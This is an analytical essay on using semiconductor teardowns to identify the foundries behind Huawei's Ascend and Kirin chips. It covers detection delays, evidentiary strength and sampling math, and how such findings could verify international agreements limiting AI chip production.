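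The date of sale determines whether exporting the memory broke the HBM rule, but a stack from November 2024 can look exactly like one from February 2025. Accounts of the rule's scope also differ. Bloomberg says the controls cover HBM2 and anything newer, while Patel and colleagues say they cover only memory more advanced than HBM2E. Under the second description, the rule would not have covered the memory that TechInsights found. Knowingly selling the memory for Huawei would raise a separate problem under the Entity List.

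Some of the memory may have arrived after the deadline through a scheme, described by Patel and colleagues, in which companies supplied China with non-functional chips that had HBM attached. Notebookcheck reports that the buyers could then remove the memory and reuse it. Careful examination might reveal traces of earlier soldering, which would be one of the few kinds of teardown evidence about how a part reached Huawei. TechInsights has not publicly reported any such traces.

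### The Ascend 950

Apparently no one had published a physical teardown of Huawei's current accelerator, the Ascend 950, by October 2026, so accounts of its manufacture are inferences. Epoch AI states that SMIC makes the compute dies on N+3. This is plausible for a Chinese chip of 2026, but people made similar claims about the 910B.

Epoch AI describes two compute dies of about 400 square millimetres each, replacing the 910C's two dies of about 665, and suggests that Huawei made the dies smaller to improve yield. The formula supports this explanation, because at 0.3 fatal defects per square centimetre, 30 percent of the smaller dies would have none, about twice the share for the larger ones. Huawei would have less reason to make this change if the foundry's process had few defects, so the smaller dies are indirect evidence that SMIC is the foundry.

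SemiAnalysis ran software tests on a working 950PR, one of two versions of the chip. In *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, Shan and Patel (2026) describe a test in which each memory read supplies the address of the next, so the core must finish one read before starting another. They ran it on each core and compared the delays at matching addresses. The cores fell into two groups, as expected if the package contains two compute dies. A similar test slowed sharply when run on more than 56 of the chip's vector cores at once, which is consistent with a design of 28 main cores with two vector cores each.

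Measuring delays can reveal a chip's layout without damaging it, which is useful when the chip is hard to buy. It can't identify the foundry, because the delays depend on the design and clock speed as well as the transistors.

The two accounts also disagree about the memory. Shan and Patel describe their 950PR as having 128 gibibytes of HBM, and the chip's management software also labels the memory as HBM. Epoch AI thinks the 950PR uses a slower kind of memory, partly because a purported picture shows the memory modules too far from the compute dies for HBM. Both the software label and the unauthenticated picture are weak evidence. An X-ray of one package would probably show which kind of memory the chip uses.

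Identifying the foundry would require a cross-section, to compare the chip's pitches with those of N+3. The 950's die is smaller than those in the Sophgo order, so it can't have come from that order, but Huawei could have used a new intermediary. Patel and colleagues believe that Huawei still obtains network chips and server processors from TSMC through shell companies, and that some of these chips are made on a 5-nanometre process. According to TrendForce, CSIS has given a similar warning and thinks Huawei could try the same approach with Samsung or Intel.

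## How long it takes to find out

Huawei was mass-producing the Ascend 950PR in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, but six months later nobody had published a cross-section of one. By contrast, a finding on the Kirin 9000S came out less than a week after the chip went on sale.

The full delay runs from the day a foundry starts a wafer to the day the public learns who made the chip. It includes manufacture, packaging, storage, sale, acquisition by a laboratory, analysis and reporting. For phones, most of the delay comes before the sale. For data-centre chips, storage and acquisition can add a year or more.

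### Dates for six chips

The table counts from the time when an outsider might first have obtained each chip, so it leaves out manufacture and most storage.

| Chip | In production or on sale | First public finding | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| MinerVa mining chip | July 2021 | July 2022 | about 12 months |
| Ascend 910B | 2022 | October 2024 | about 2 years |
| Kirin 9000S | 30 August 2023 | 4 September 2023 | 5 days |
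| Ascend 910C | early 2025 | 3 October 2025 | up to 9 months |
| Kirin 9030 | late November 2025 | 11 December 2025 | about 2 weeks |
| Ascend 950PR | first quarter of 2026 | none by early October 2026 | over 6 months |

The starting dates are less certain than the dates of the findings. MinerVa's date comes from the company's statement about production, which Tom's Hardware treats as the start of shipping. For the Kirin 9000S, Gizchina's *Unveiling the Inner Secrets of the Huawei Mate 60 Pro* says that Huawei listed the phone in its online shop on 30 August without a launch event. Other accounts put the first sales a day earlier.

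The 910B's dates are the hardest to establish. The product existed in 2022, but Tom's Hardware puts TSMC's production of the diverted dies in 2023 and 2024. A card sold in 2022 may therefore have held a different die. If so, TechInsights found the TSMC die less than two years after TSMC began making it.

### Before the chip goes on sale

The best public figures for manufacturing time come from JP Morgan. The bank estimates that SMIC needs about six months to turn a blank wafer into finished dies, according to 3DTested's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs*, a copy of a 2025 Tom's Hardware article. Packaging and module assembly take another two months, so an Ascend 910C made at SMIC takes about eight months in all. The article gives 90 to 100 days for a wafer on TSMC's 7-nanometre-class processes and 30 to 60 days for advanced packaging, or roughly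 four to five months in total.

The article attributes SMIC's slowness mainly to multi-patterning, but says this can't be the whole explanation. TSMC's first 7-nanometre process also used only DUV machines and didn't take nearly as long. SMIC may have too few of the better machines, so wafers have to wait, or its plant may be less efficient. The reason matters for detection because, if most of the six months is waiting time, SMIC could push a small urgent batch through much faster than the average.

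Phone processors made on the same class of process probably take a similar time, except that their packaging is simpler. If the first Kirin 9000S wafers took six months, SMIC must have started them by the end of February 2023, and TechInsights would have published its finding at least six months after that start. Only the last five days came after the phone went on sale, so a faster laboratory could have saved at most five days.

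A teardown also has to wait until there is a chip to buy. SMIC had to run test wafers for months or years to develop its 7-nanometre process, and those wafers never went on sale. Abt wrote in a TechInsights piece about the MinerVa chip that SMIC had been working on 7-nanometre technology for many years. If an agreement banned development as well as production, a violation would begin long before a chip went on sale.

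Phone chips usually spend little time in storage, because the maker wants to sell each model while it is new. Dies for the Ascend 910C were stored much longer. TSMC stopped shipments to the customer behind the diverted dies in October 2024, so even the last of them left TSMC almost a year before the 910C finding became public. Dies from 2023 could have been more than two years old by then. Patel and colleagues write that this stockpile supplied Huawei through 2024 and 2025.

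### Getting the chip to a laboratory

Anyone in China could buy a Mate 60 Pro, and TechInsights had one in Ottawa within a week of the launch. The company announced that its team had analysed the phone "in the last 24 hours". It was advertising its own speed, but the dates leave little room for exaggeration, because the whole process, including getting the phone from China to Canada, took five or six days.

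Nothing comparable has happened with an accelerator. TechInsights announced its first 910C analyses on 25 August 2025 but didn't say when the chip had arrived, so outsiders can't separate the months spent finding a card from the days or weeks spent studying it. Finding the card probably took most of the time, since the first look at a phone chip took about a day.

It took a year to identify the process used in MinerVa's chip, even though TechInsights bought the chip on the open market. The most likely reason is that nobody was looking at such products. According to Tom's Hardware, SMIC and its partner Innosilicon had announced in 2020 that a chip design for N+1 was ready for manufacture, but a small mining chip from an obscure company was an unlikely place to look for the process. A new Huawei phone, by contrast, draws attention from laboratories across the industry. A chipmaker could therefore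 delay discovery by first using a new process in a product that attracts little attention, whether or not SMIC did so deliberately.

How long it takes also depends on how many laboratories can do the work. Ahmad and Wagner report that SemiAnalysis spent about a year and a half building its own laboratory. If China's restrictions or a change of owner stopped TechInsights from doing teardowns, a replacement starting from scratch would need about as long before it could open its first chip.

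### When the finding becomes public

Laboratories don't always publish as soon as they have an answer. TechInsights gave its first 910C analyses to subscribers 39 days before the results became public on 3 October. SemiAnalysis does teardowns for paying clients and later releases some of them for free.

Those directly affected may find out before the public does, as TSMC did about the die in the Ascend 910B. On 23 October 2024, Reuters reported that TSMC had informed the US Commerce Department "a couple of weeks ago", according to its source (The Japan Times, 2024). The public dates in the table are therefore the latest dates by which governments could have known. An intelligence agency with its own laboratory could have known much earlier without telling anyone.

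### A first identification and a full report

A first identification only has to establish which known process the chip matches, or that it matches none. A few measurements are enough, and a laboratory that already has the right reference chip can make them within days. A full report takes months because it describes how the foundry built every layer.

The Kirin 9030 shows the difference. TechInsights based its first finding, of 11 December 2025, on what it called an "exploratory" analysis. The later work came out in stages:

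| Date | Publication | Time after first finding |
|---|---|---|
| 18 December 2025 | Early teardown of the phone | 1 week |
| 26 February 2026 | Detailed teardown of the phone | 11 weeks |
| 13 March 2026 | Structure and materials of the processor | 3 months |
| 14 June 2026 | Independent measurements by SemiAnalysis | 6 months |
| By 28 August 2026 | Reconstructed manufacturing steps and masks | up to 8½ months |

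TechInsights' March report, *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro (SMIC N+3) Huawei Mate 80 Process Analysis* (2026), covers the transistors, the contacts above them and the wiring, with electron-microscope images and materials analysis. TechInsights explains that its earlier work established which process SMIC used, and that the last stage examined how SMIC implemented it.

None of the later reports overturned the first identification, but the Kirin 9030 was a fairly easy case because TechInsights already had several N+2 chips to compare it with. An agreement might also depend on something that only the slower work can address, such as whether the foundry used EUV light on a particular layer. Anyone relying on the first announcement would then have to wait several more months for an answer, and might not be able to get one from the silicon at all.

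Independent confirmation took another six months, during which the public had only one laboratory's conclusion and no published pitches. A government could shorten this wait by paying a second laboratory to examine the same chip immediately.

### Faster imaging

Imaging a whole chip is the slowest part of laboratory work, and the US government has tried to speed it up. IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services, ran a programme called RAVEN (Rapid Analysis of Various Emerging Nanoelectronics). It aimed to build a tool that could image every layer of a 10-nanometre chip, with up to 13 metal layers, over one square centimetre in less than 25 days.

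At 10 nanometres per pixel, an image of one square centimetre contains a trillion pixels. At 10 microseconds per pixel, the speed used in the smart-card study by Wilson and colleagues, a single microscope would take 116 days to image one layer and about four years to image 13. RAVEN's goal therefore required a tool about 60 times as fast.

Published X-ray results are further from RAVEN's target. The fast scan at Diamond Light Source took just under three hours to cover a cube 20 micrometres on a side. If a chip's wiring is 5 micrometres thick, one square centimetre of it has the volume of 62,500 such cubes and would take about 21 years to scan at that speed. No public result shows a tool meeting the target, though results from an intelligence programme may not be public.

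Even if RAVEN had succeeded, the dates in the first table would have changed little, because twenty-five days is much longer than TechInsights needed to identify the Kirin 9000S from a few small areas. A RAVEN tool would mainly help with recovering a complete circuit or checking the unsliced parts of a die for anything unusual.

### How many chips exist before the first finding

The damage done by a slow finding depends on how fast the factory is working. Suppose that it finishes r chips a month, that each chip takes m months to make, and that a laboratory publishes its finding d months after the first shipment. Then

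finished chips = r × d, and unfinished chips = r × m.

The following example uses a new accelerator with a production rate like that of the Ascend 950PR. Every input is an assumption:

- **Rate:** r is 62,500 a month. Epoch AI cites a report that Huawei plans to ship 750,000 of the 950PR in 2026, and the example spreads these evenly over the year.
- **Manufacture:** m is eight months, JP Morgan's estimate for a 910C made at SMIC.
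- **Storage:** none. The maker ships each chip as soon as it is finished.
- **Detection:** d is nine months, the upper end of the delay for the 910C.
- **Continuity:** the factory runs at the full rate from the start and doesn't slow down before the finding.

By the time of the finding, 17 months after the first wafer, the maker has finished 562,500 chips (62,500 × 9) and has another 500,000 in production (62,500 × 8).

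The least realistic assumption is probably that production ran at the full rate from the start. If output instead rose steadily from zero to 62,500 chips a month over the nine months, the maker would have finished about 281,000. Time in storage would raise the total by another 62,500 for each month the chips spent in a warehouse.

If a laboratory could get the accelerator as easily as a phone and published after a week, the maker would have finished only about 14,400 chips by then, but would still have 500,000 in production. Fast laboratory work greatly reduces the number of chips already in use, but not the number the factory started before anyone could buy one.

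SMIC was already making the Kirin 9000S, the chip in Huawei's Mate 60 Pro, in volume when TechInsights published its finding on 4 September. Huawei reportedly sold 1.6 million of the phones in the first six weeks. Even if SMIC had worked as quickly as TSMC, it would have had to start the wafers for all of them before that date.

### Chips that are never sold

All of this assumes that the maker sells the chip, which a company making accelerators for its own data centres doesn't have to do. 3DTested notes that Huawei uses Ascends in its own AI data centres and may also supply others. If Huawei kept a new model to itself, there would be no card to buy, and d in the formula would have no upper limit.

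A sample might still get out if an employee took one or a broken card ended up with a scrap dealer. Data-centre operators also replace old equipment, but usually only after several years. If the owner rented out computing time, customers could run timing tests like those SemiAnalysis ran on the 950PR, though these wouldn't identify the foundry.

A maker could also sell one version of a product and keep another under the same name. A state that wanted to hide a banned process could sell accelerators with permitted dies and keep those with banned dies in a guarded building. Laboratories would then correctly report that every card they had opened complied with the agreement. The absence of a suspicious chip on the market is therefore only weak evidence that none exists.

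### The comparison with nuclear material

Nuclear inspectors have had to decide how quick is quick enough. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sets target times for detecting the diversion of nuclear material from peaceful use. An older edition of its safeguards glossary gives the standard targets:

| Material | Target detection time |
|---|---|
| Direct-use material, not irradiated (such as separated plutonium) | 1 month |
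| Direct-use material, irradiated (such as plutonium in spent fuel) | 3 months |
| Indirect-use material (such as low-enriched uranium) | 1 year |

These lengths come from an estimate of how long a state would need to turn each material into weapon parts. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes the estimate's pessimistic assumptions: the state already has the necessary facilities, has tested its methods and has built the weapon's non-nuclear parts. The agency may accept longer times if it has concluded that a state has no undeclared nuclear material or activities. The targets determine how often inspectors visit, but they don't guarantee that inspectors will detect a diversion in time.

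The nuclear targets are meant to give warning before the material becomes a weapon. The equivalent for chips would be a warning before the wafer becomes a working processor, which at SMIC would allow about eight months. A teardown can't give that warning because it needs a finished chip, so someone would have to inspect the factory. The date of sale is the wrong starting point, but measured from it, the phone findings would meet even the one-month target, the 910C finding would meet only the one-year target, and the 910B finding would probably meet none.

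Teardowns also have an advantage in this comparison, because a state needs only a small amount of plutonium for one bomb, whereas a handful of banned accelerators is nearly useless for training a large AI model. An agreement could therefore base its target time on how many chips the parties could tolerate. If the limit were 100,000 and the factory finished 62,500 a month, a laboratory would have 1.6 months from the first shipment. A repeat of the Kirin 9030's timing would meet that target, but a repeat of the 910C's would miss it by more than seven months.

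### What a late finding can still do

A late finding can cut off further supply, as it did with the TSMC dies in the Ascend 910B, but Huawei kept the dies it already had and continued building accelerators with them for at least another year.

TSMC could stop the supply because it controlled the next shipment. If a state broke an agreement in its own factories, outsiders couldn't stop it from finishing the 500,000 chips in the example. They could refuse to sell it more equipment, demand inspections or stop observing the agreement themselves. These responses would affect later production more than the chips already made.

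A late finding also makes the next one easier, because the laboratory adds the chip's measurements to its reference library. The prospect of eventual discovery may deter a state that expects to lose more from the response than it gains from the chips, but it is much less likely to deter one that needs the chips for only a year.

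## What a teardown would count for as treaty evidence

A finding can prompt a response only if other governments believe it. Suppose several states had agreed to limit the manufacture of advanced chips, and one offered a teardown as proof that another had cheated. The accuser would have to show that a factory in the accused state made the chip after the agreement took effect, and that the agreement forbids that factory or its process.

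### What the accuser would have to prove

A teardown could most easily prove a breach of a ban on a particular process. If the agreement banned SMIC's N+3, a laboratory could recognise the process from its gate, M0 and M1 pitches. A ban on EUV machines would be harder to enforce this way, because the pitches usually don't show whether the foundry used EUV. A ban on one named fab would be harder still, because nobody has publicly shown how to tell which of two fabs made a processor when both fabs run the same process.

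Linking a die to a state depends on identifying the foundry. SMIC and Hua Hong both manufacture in China, so SMIC's reported licensing of its process would matter little to an agreement between states, but a lot to one that named companies. If a Chinese foundry opened an advanced plant abroad or licensed its process to a foreign company, matching a die to that process would no longer show that it was made in China. TSMC already has plants in several countries, so a match with one of its processes doesn't necessarily identify a country.

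The die's manufacturing date is the hardest thing to prove, because neither the process nor a date code on the package shows it. The accuser would have a reasonable case if the chip came out several years after the agreement took effect and differed from everything in the reference library. Even then, the accused state could have developed the process in secret and stored the dies before the agreement took effect.

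### How the accused state could reply

The accused party's obvious reply is that the chip is old stock. This is plausible because Huawei's Ascend 910C was a new product built from stockpiled dies. The accuser can't refute the claim with a microscope, but the parties can prepare for it by counting and marking their existing chips when the agreement begins. A party found with an unmarked chip would then have to explain it. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report from an Oxford University research group, describes a registry that would record a unique identifier and an owner for every AI chip. The report suggests that adhesive glitter and photographs might be enough if inspectors only needed to update the registry occasionally, presumably because a random pattern of glitter is hard to copy.

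Without such a baseline, the accuser could compare the number of chips the state has sold since the agreement took effect with the most it could have held at that time. If the state could have held at most 500,000 chips and has since sold 900,000, it must have made at least 400,000 of them after the agreement took effect. The accuser would need sales and factory data, and estimates of a stockpile can be rough, as they were for Huawei's store of TSMC dies.

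The state could also say that someone else made the chip, which has been true before. People credited SMIC with both the Kirin 9006C and the Ascend 910B, but TSMC had made the dies. This is still the easiest reply to test, because the state would be naming a foreign foundry whose chips are on sale for comparison. That foundry can also search its own orders for the layout, as TSMC presumably did in 2024.

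A third possibility is that the accuser planted the specimen. Faking a modern die from scratch would take a fab that could reproduce the process, so a claim that the die itself was faked would be hard to believe. It would be much easier to put a genuine older die in a newly marked package, or to lie about where the chip came from. A laboratory that bought one card from a middleman can't rule this out. The accuser would have a much stronger case if several governments had bought specimens separately, or if inspectors had taken the chip from the accused state's own data centre.

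Governments may not be able to use their best specimens. A chip that a company never sold might reach a foreign laboratory only through an intelligence agency, and the agency may not want to reveal how it got the chip. Harack and colleagues call this the disclosure dilemma. A state that hides the source can't document the chain of custody, and the accused can then say the chip was planted.

The accused state might also refuse to answer. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in the RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, point out that an agreement can define refusal to cooperate as itself a violation, and that nuclear inspectors presume such a refusal indicates a substantive violation. An agreement on chips could oblige a state to explain an anomalous chip within, say, 60 days. The teardown would then only have to show that the chip was anomalous, which is much easier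 than proving that the state had cheated.

### Why uranium is easier

Uranium for power stations differs from uranium for bombs mainly in its share of the isotope uranium-235. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent, most reactor fuel 3 to 5 percent, and uranium for weapons about 90 percent. If an agreement limits a plant to 5 percent and an inspector finds material there enriched to 60 percent, the measurement alone shows the breach, regardless of which machines enriched the uranium or who designed them.

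In chemical weapons verification, identifying a substance and tracing its origin are also separate problems. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lists the chemicals it controls. OPCW's factsheet *Sampling and Analysis* describes the aim of laboratory work as proving whether a sample contains one of these chemicals. The organisation was still working on how to trace a chemical's origin long after it had mastered identification. OPCW (2020) reports that its scientific advisers recommended setting up a working group on the provenance of chemical samples.

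With chips, the accuser usually has to prove where the chip came from. Suppose an agreement allowed one declared plant to make 5,000 wafers a month on N+3 and banned the process everywhere else. A second, hidden plant could use the same masks and produce dies with the same floorplan, pitches and materials. Those dies would violate the agreement because of where they were made, which a cross-section doesn't show. A cross-section also doesn't show whether a die from the declared plant came from a wafer over the monthly limit.

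The parties could avoid part of this problem by limiting something that a laboratory can measure. A ban on gate pitches below 60 nanometres would allow N+2, at 63, and forbid N+3, at 57. A single die would show a breach, and the accuser would not have to name the plant, though the questions of date and country would remain. But the ban would also cover ordinary phone chips, which governments may not want to give up, and it would let a state make as many large AI accelerators as it liked on N+2.

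### What "high confidence" is worth

TechInsights attributed the Kirin 9010 and Kirin 9006C "with high confidence". That wording is normal in a commercial report, but a government deciding whether to abandon an agreement would want to know how often such findings are wrong.

The likelihood ratio, which measures the strength of a single matching feature, can also be applied to a laboratory's overall verdict. It is the chance that the laboratory reports a banned process when the chip really was made on one, divided by the chance that it reports one when the chip is innocent. Suppose that the laboratory recognises 95 percent of banned chips and wrongly accuses 1 percent of lawful ones. The ratio is then 0.95 / 0.01 = 95. To use it, multiply the odds of a violation before the test by the ratio:

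odds after the test = odds before the test × likelihood ratio.

If a government saw a 1 percent chance before the teardown that the chip was illicit, the report would raise the odds from 1 to 99 to 95 to 99, a probability of 49 percent. A government that started at 50 percent would end at 99 percent. The same report could therefore convince the accuser's allies and leave everyone else undecided, without either group reasoning badly.

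The table shows how the result changes with the false-alarm rate and with a second laboratory. All the inputs are assumptions, including that each laboratory still recognises 95 percent of banned chips. In the last two rows, both laboratories identify the chip as banned.

| Test | Likelihood ratio | Probability after, from 1% | Probability after, from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One laboratory, 1% false alarms | 95 | 49% | 99% |
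| One laboratory, 0.1% false alarms | 950 | 91% | 99.9% |
| Two laboratories, 1% each, unrelated errors | 9,025 | 99% | 99.99% |
| Two laboratories, 1% each, half of the errors shared | 180 | 64% | 99.4% |

A second laboratory helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first's. If half of each laboratory's false alarms come from the same mislabelled reference chip, most of the benefit disappears. Shared errors are plausible because a laboratory new to the field may learn what N+2 looks like from a rival's published results.

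These ratios apply only to the process. A die made the week before the agreement took effect looks the same as one made the week after, so the ratio for the date is 1 and the teardown gives no evidence about it. A government that was 99 percent sure of the process, 90 percent sure of the country given that process, and 50 percent sure of the date given both would be only 45 percent sure of a violation (0.99 × 0.9 × 0.5).

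Nobody outside the laboratories can give real error rates for foundry attribution. It is uncertain whether anyone has published a blind test. TechInsights' public summaries and the SemiAnalysis teardown of the Kirin 9030 don't cite one or give an error rate, and any tests that governments have run may be secret. The Sandia experiment comes closest, but its program only had to choose between two known fabs.

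TechInsights' record is good but short. Between 2022 and 2025, the company or the press published its attributions for the processors in eight Huawei and MinerVa products, and none is known to be wrong. Even if all eight are right, that is weak evidence about the error rate, because a laboratory that was wrong 31 percent of the time would still have a 5 percent chance of getting all eight right. The analysts also weren't working blind, since for several of the products they knew that the chip was Huawei's and that most people suspected SMIC.

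The attributions can be reliable even without a known error rate. The gate pitches of N+2 and N+3 differ by much more than the likely measurement error, and TSMC never disputed the finding on the Ascend 910B. But a state rejecting a finding could fairly say that the accuser had no measured basis for its confidence.

A useful test would give laboratories unmarked dies from known foundries. Some should come from processes that aren't in the laboratories' libraries, and the laboratories should be allowed to answer "don't know." To show with 95 percent confidence that its false-alarm rate is below 1 percent, a laboratory would have to examine 299 innocent dies without a false alarm. Full cross-sections of that many dies would be expensive, though several laboratories could share the cost of preparing the dies.

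### How many chips to open

The same arithmetic determines how many chips inspectors have to sample. If a share p of a state's chips is illicit, a chip picked at random is lawful with probability 1 − p, and n chips are all lawful with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of catching at least one illicit chip is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n.

| Illicit share | Chips needed for a 95% chance | Chance with only three chips |
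|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 27% |
| 5% | 59 | 14% |
| 1% | 299 | 3% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 0.3% |

The required sample size hardly depends on how many chips the state has, as long as that number is much larger than the sample. A sample of 59 works about as well for a million chips as for ten thousand. This helps the inspectors, but a small share of a large output can still be a lot of chips. At 62,500 accelerators a month, the rate assumed earlier for a product like the Ascend 950PR, 5 percent is 37,500 a year.

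The formula assumes that the laboratory recognises every illicit chip it opens. If it recognises only 95 percent of them, it must open 62 chips instead of 59 to detect an illicit share of 5 percent. If illicit dies are identical to lawful ones, it cannot recognise any, however many chips it opens.

A false alarm also becomes more likely as more chips are tested. With a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, a laboratory that opened 299 lawful chips would have a 95 percent chance of wrongly flagging at least one. Inspectors could reduce this risk by sending another piece of each flagged die to a second laboratory. If the two laboratories' errors were unrelated, the chance that both would wrongly flag the same chip would fall to about 3 percent. If half of the errors were shared, it would still be about 78 percent. A large sampling programme therefore needs more accurate laboratories than a single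 investigation does.

Chips bought on the market aren't a random sample, because the seller decides what to sell. If a state kept its illicit chips for itself, none would appear on the market, however many the country had. Fifty-nine cards from one shipment may also all contain dies from the same few wafers, which would make them little better as evidence than one card. Opening three accelerators bought from dealers therefore doesn't measure how common illicit dies are.

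To draw a random sample, inspectors need a list of chips, which a complete registry would provide, and the right to take the ones they choose. Harack and colleagues think it is infeasible to inspect every AI chip frequently, because millions already exist, but that a reasonable number of inspectors could carry out random inspections. A sample from a registry would include only declared chips, so inspectors would have to search for undeclared ones by other means.

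### How chemical weapons inspectors handle samples

The OPCW has already dealt with several of these problems. According to its factsheet, inspectors split a sample into eight portions. They give one to the inspected state, use two for on-site analysis and keep five in case they need outside laboratories. If they do, at least two independent laboratories analyse the material. If the inspected state disputes the result, it can test its own portion, which makes it much harder to claim that a laboratory invented the finding.

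Custody begins when a sample is collected. The convention makes the OPCW's director-general responsible for protecting samples. Its rules on alleged chemical attacks, as reproduced by Acts Online, require the final report to give the place and time of sampling. The rules also cover impurities that the laboratory finds in the sample, which can hold clues to how a chemical was made, as the shape of a trench can to a foundry's equipment.

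The laboratories have to pass regular tests. OPCW's *Designated Laboratories* explains that these cover chain of custody and reporting as well as chemistry. According to conference slides by Atas, each participant receives a prepared sample, a control containing known chemicals, and a blank of similar material with nothing added, so any chemical reported in the blank is a false alarm.

To become a designated laboratory, an applicant needs formal accreditation and either three As or two As and a B in three consecutive tests. OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026) lists the grades of 29 laboratories in 24 countries, including four laboratories that are temporarily suspended. The suspended laboratories are probably the four with a C or a D among their last three results, which are in India, Japan, Poland and Romania. A suspended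 laboratory receives no real samples until it regains its status.

The list includes two laboratories each in China, Russia and the United States, and one in Iran. A state accused of a violation may therefore have its own scientists in the network, working to the same standard as the accuser's. The OPCW doesn't disclose which laboratories worked on a case. This protects the laboratories from pressure, but outsiders have to trust the OPCW's choice.

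The OPCW also controls the reference library. Its factsheet describes a database of more than 5,000 chemicals. The OPCW's own laboratory and designated laboratories contribute entries, external experts check them, and the Executive Council, a committee of member states, approves them. The factsheet lists false positives as one of the main challenges, because a wrong result can have serious political consequences, and warns that a chemical may be missing from the database.

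Much of this could work for chips. A die is harder to divide than a liquid, but its pitches repeat across the whole surface, so a laboratory could photograph a 12-millimetre die, saw it into quarters and send them to different places. Each quarter would contain more than enough gates and wires to identify the process. Sending each place a different chip from the same box would be riskier, because the chips' contents may differ, as the memory did in TechInsights' samples of the Ascend 910C.

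The reference library would be harder to build than one for chemicals, which don't change. Foundries introduce a new process every few years and adjust the existing ones in between. Each state would have to supply dies from every process it runs, with inspectors present when the dies come off the line. Foundries would probably object that this would reveal trade secrets. The objection is weak for processes whose chips are already on sale, because anyone with an electron microscope can measure those chips, but stronger for processes still in development.

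### How today's practice compares

The public findings on Chinese chips meet few of these standards, mainly because the laboratories that produced them are businesses with paying customers. TechInsights sells its full reports. SemiAnalysis published many of its Kirin 9030 measurements for free but kept its analysis of the manufacturing steps, and part of its comparison of the phone's packages, for subscribers. A government could buy both reports but could not share them with every party to an agreement without permission. The accused state would also have no specimen of its own to test.

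Another weakness is that few laboratories do this work. Ahmad and Wagner say that TechInsights had "virtually no credible competition for decades". They have an obvious interest in saying so, since the same article promotes their new laboratory, claims that SemiAnalysis has higher revenue than TechInsights and repeatedly invites readers to commission a teardown. But if they are even roughly right, almost nobody could check TechInsights' public attributions before 2026. Rivalry gives each firm a reason to look for the other's mistakes, but also a reason to exaggerate them.

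Both firms are also North American, and the chips that made the news were Chinese. China has put TechInsights on its unreliable entity list, so it would presumably reject the firm's evidence in a dispute. Even if the evidence were correct, neutral governments would have to choose between a private company's conclusion and a state's denial, because the two sides would not have agreed on a laboratory in advance.

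Academic research doesn't fill the gap. Karadağ and colleagues say that research on circuit recovery is hard to reproduce partly because it lacks shared benchmarks and because the legality of sharing data is uncertain. A laboratory that images a commercial chip may not know whether it can lawfully publish the complete images. An agreement could remove that obstacle by explicitly permitting designated laboratories to exchange them.

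### What proposals for AI agreements say

Most proposals for verifying an agreement on AI rely on chips, because chips are easier to find and count than software. Under these proposals, inspectors would mainly examine hardware to check whether it has the right safeguards or runs only permitted work. Researchers have given much less attention to identifying which factory made an unexplained chip.

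*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) suggests that inspectors visit chip factories and check a sample of chips for the required mechanisms, possibly midway through production. It cites as a precedent the IAEA's tamper-evident seals, which inspectors examine on later visits to see whether anyone has moved or used nuclear material without declaring it.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) goes further and proposes continuous monitoring of fabs with inspectors, cameras and staff interviews. The aim is to confirm that a plant has the capacity it claims and isn't making or distributing chips without authorisation. Firms would also document each transfer and storage of components along the supply chain, and inspectors would audit the inventory. This monitoring would cover where and when the foundry made a die and how many others it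 made, which the finished die doesn't record.

Harack and colleagues propose tracking specialised equipment, such as EUV machines, to identify the fabs that matter. They distinguish between checks that a state can carry out alone and checks that need the other side's cooperation. A teardown of a chip bought in a shop is the first kind, as is satellite imagery. Nuclear arms agreements relied on such unilateral checks alone for verification until the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987. Harack and colleagues think these checks can play only a supporting role in regulating AI, because they reveal too little about what the chips are doing.

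They also warn that advanced chips are very difficult to verify unless the parties build them together, partly because companies and states keep the designs and manufacturing methods secret. That warning applies mainly to showing that a chip contains no hidden function. Identifying its manufacturing process is much easier, as the teardowns of the Kirin 9000S and 9030 have shown, and needs no help from the manufacturer.

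Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to check how states use large numbers of AI chips, ranging from security features built into the chips to whistleblower programmes and national intelligence. One unsolved problem they list is how to check that a scanned chip layout matches the design its maker declared. This is close to recovering a full netlist, which still takes a lot of manual work. They also treat finding hidden data centres and chip collections as a separate task, which even a perfect inspection of declared chips would not accomplish.

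The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that warns of the dangers of advanced AI, has worked on what a strict treaty would look like. In its article on chip use, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) deals mostly with power, heat and network traffic, and with devices that could switch chips off remotely, none of which depends on knowing who made the chips. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) adds that verifiers with temporary access to a data centre's normal work could learn which patterns of power draw and network activity are harmless, and this does not depend on knowing the maker either.

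*Article VI*, If Anyone Builds It's notes on a draft treaty article about chip production, argues that the supply chain is narrow enough to monitor and hard to copy in secret, because TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips and only ASML makes EUV machines. The argument is reasonable for the newest chips, but SMIC already makes 7-nanometre-class chips without TSMC and apparently without EUV, and Hua Hong may soon do so too. Monitoring only TSMC's plants and the buyers of EUV machines would miss both companies. Covering SMIC would also require tracking the DUV machines that ASML has sold to the company.

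Inspectors inside a fab could make a teardown much stronger evidence. When an inspector takes a die from the line and seals it, its place and date are known, and the laboratory only has to identify the process, which it does well. The same dies could go into the reference library. If a laboratory later bought a chip that matched none of the declared processes, or a design that no declared plant had made, the parties would have good reason to look for an undeclared factory.
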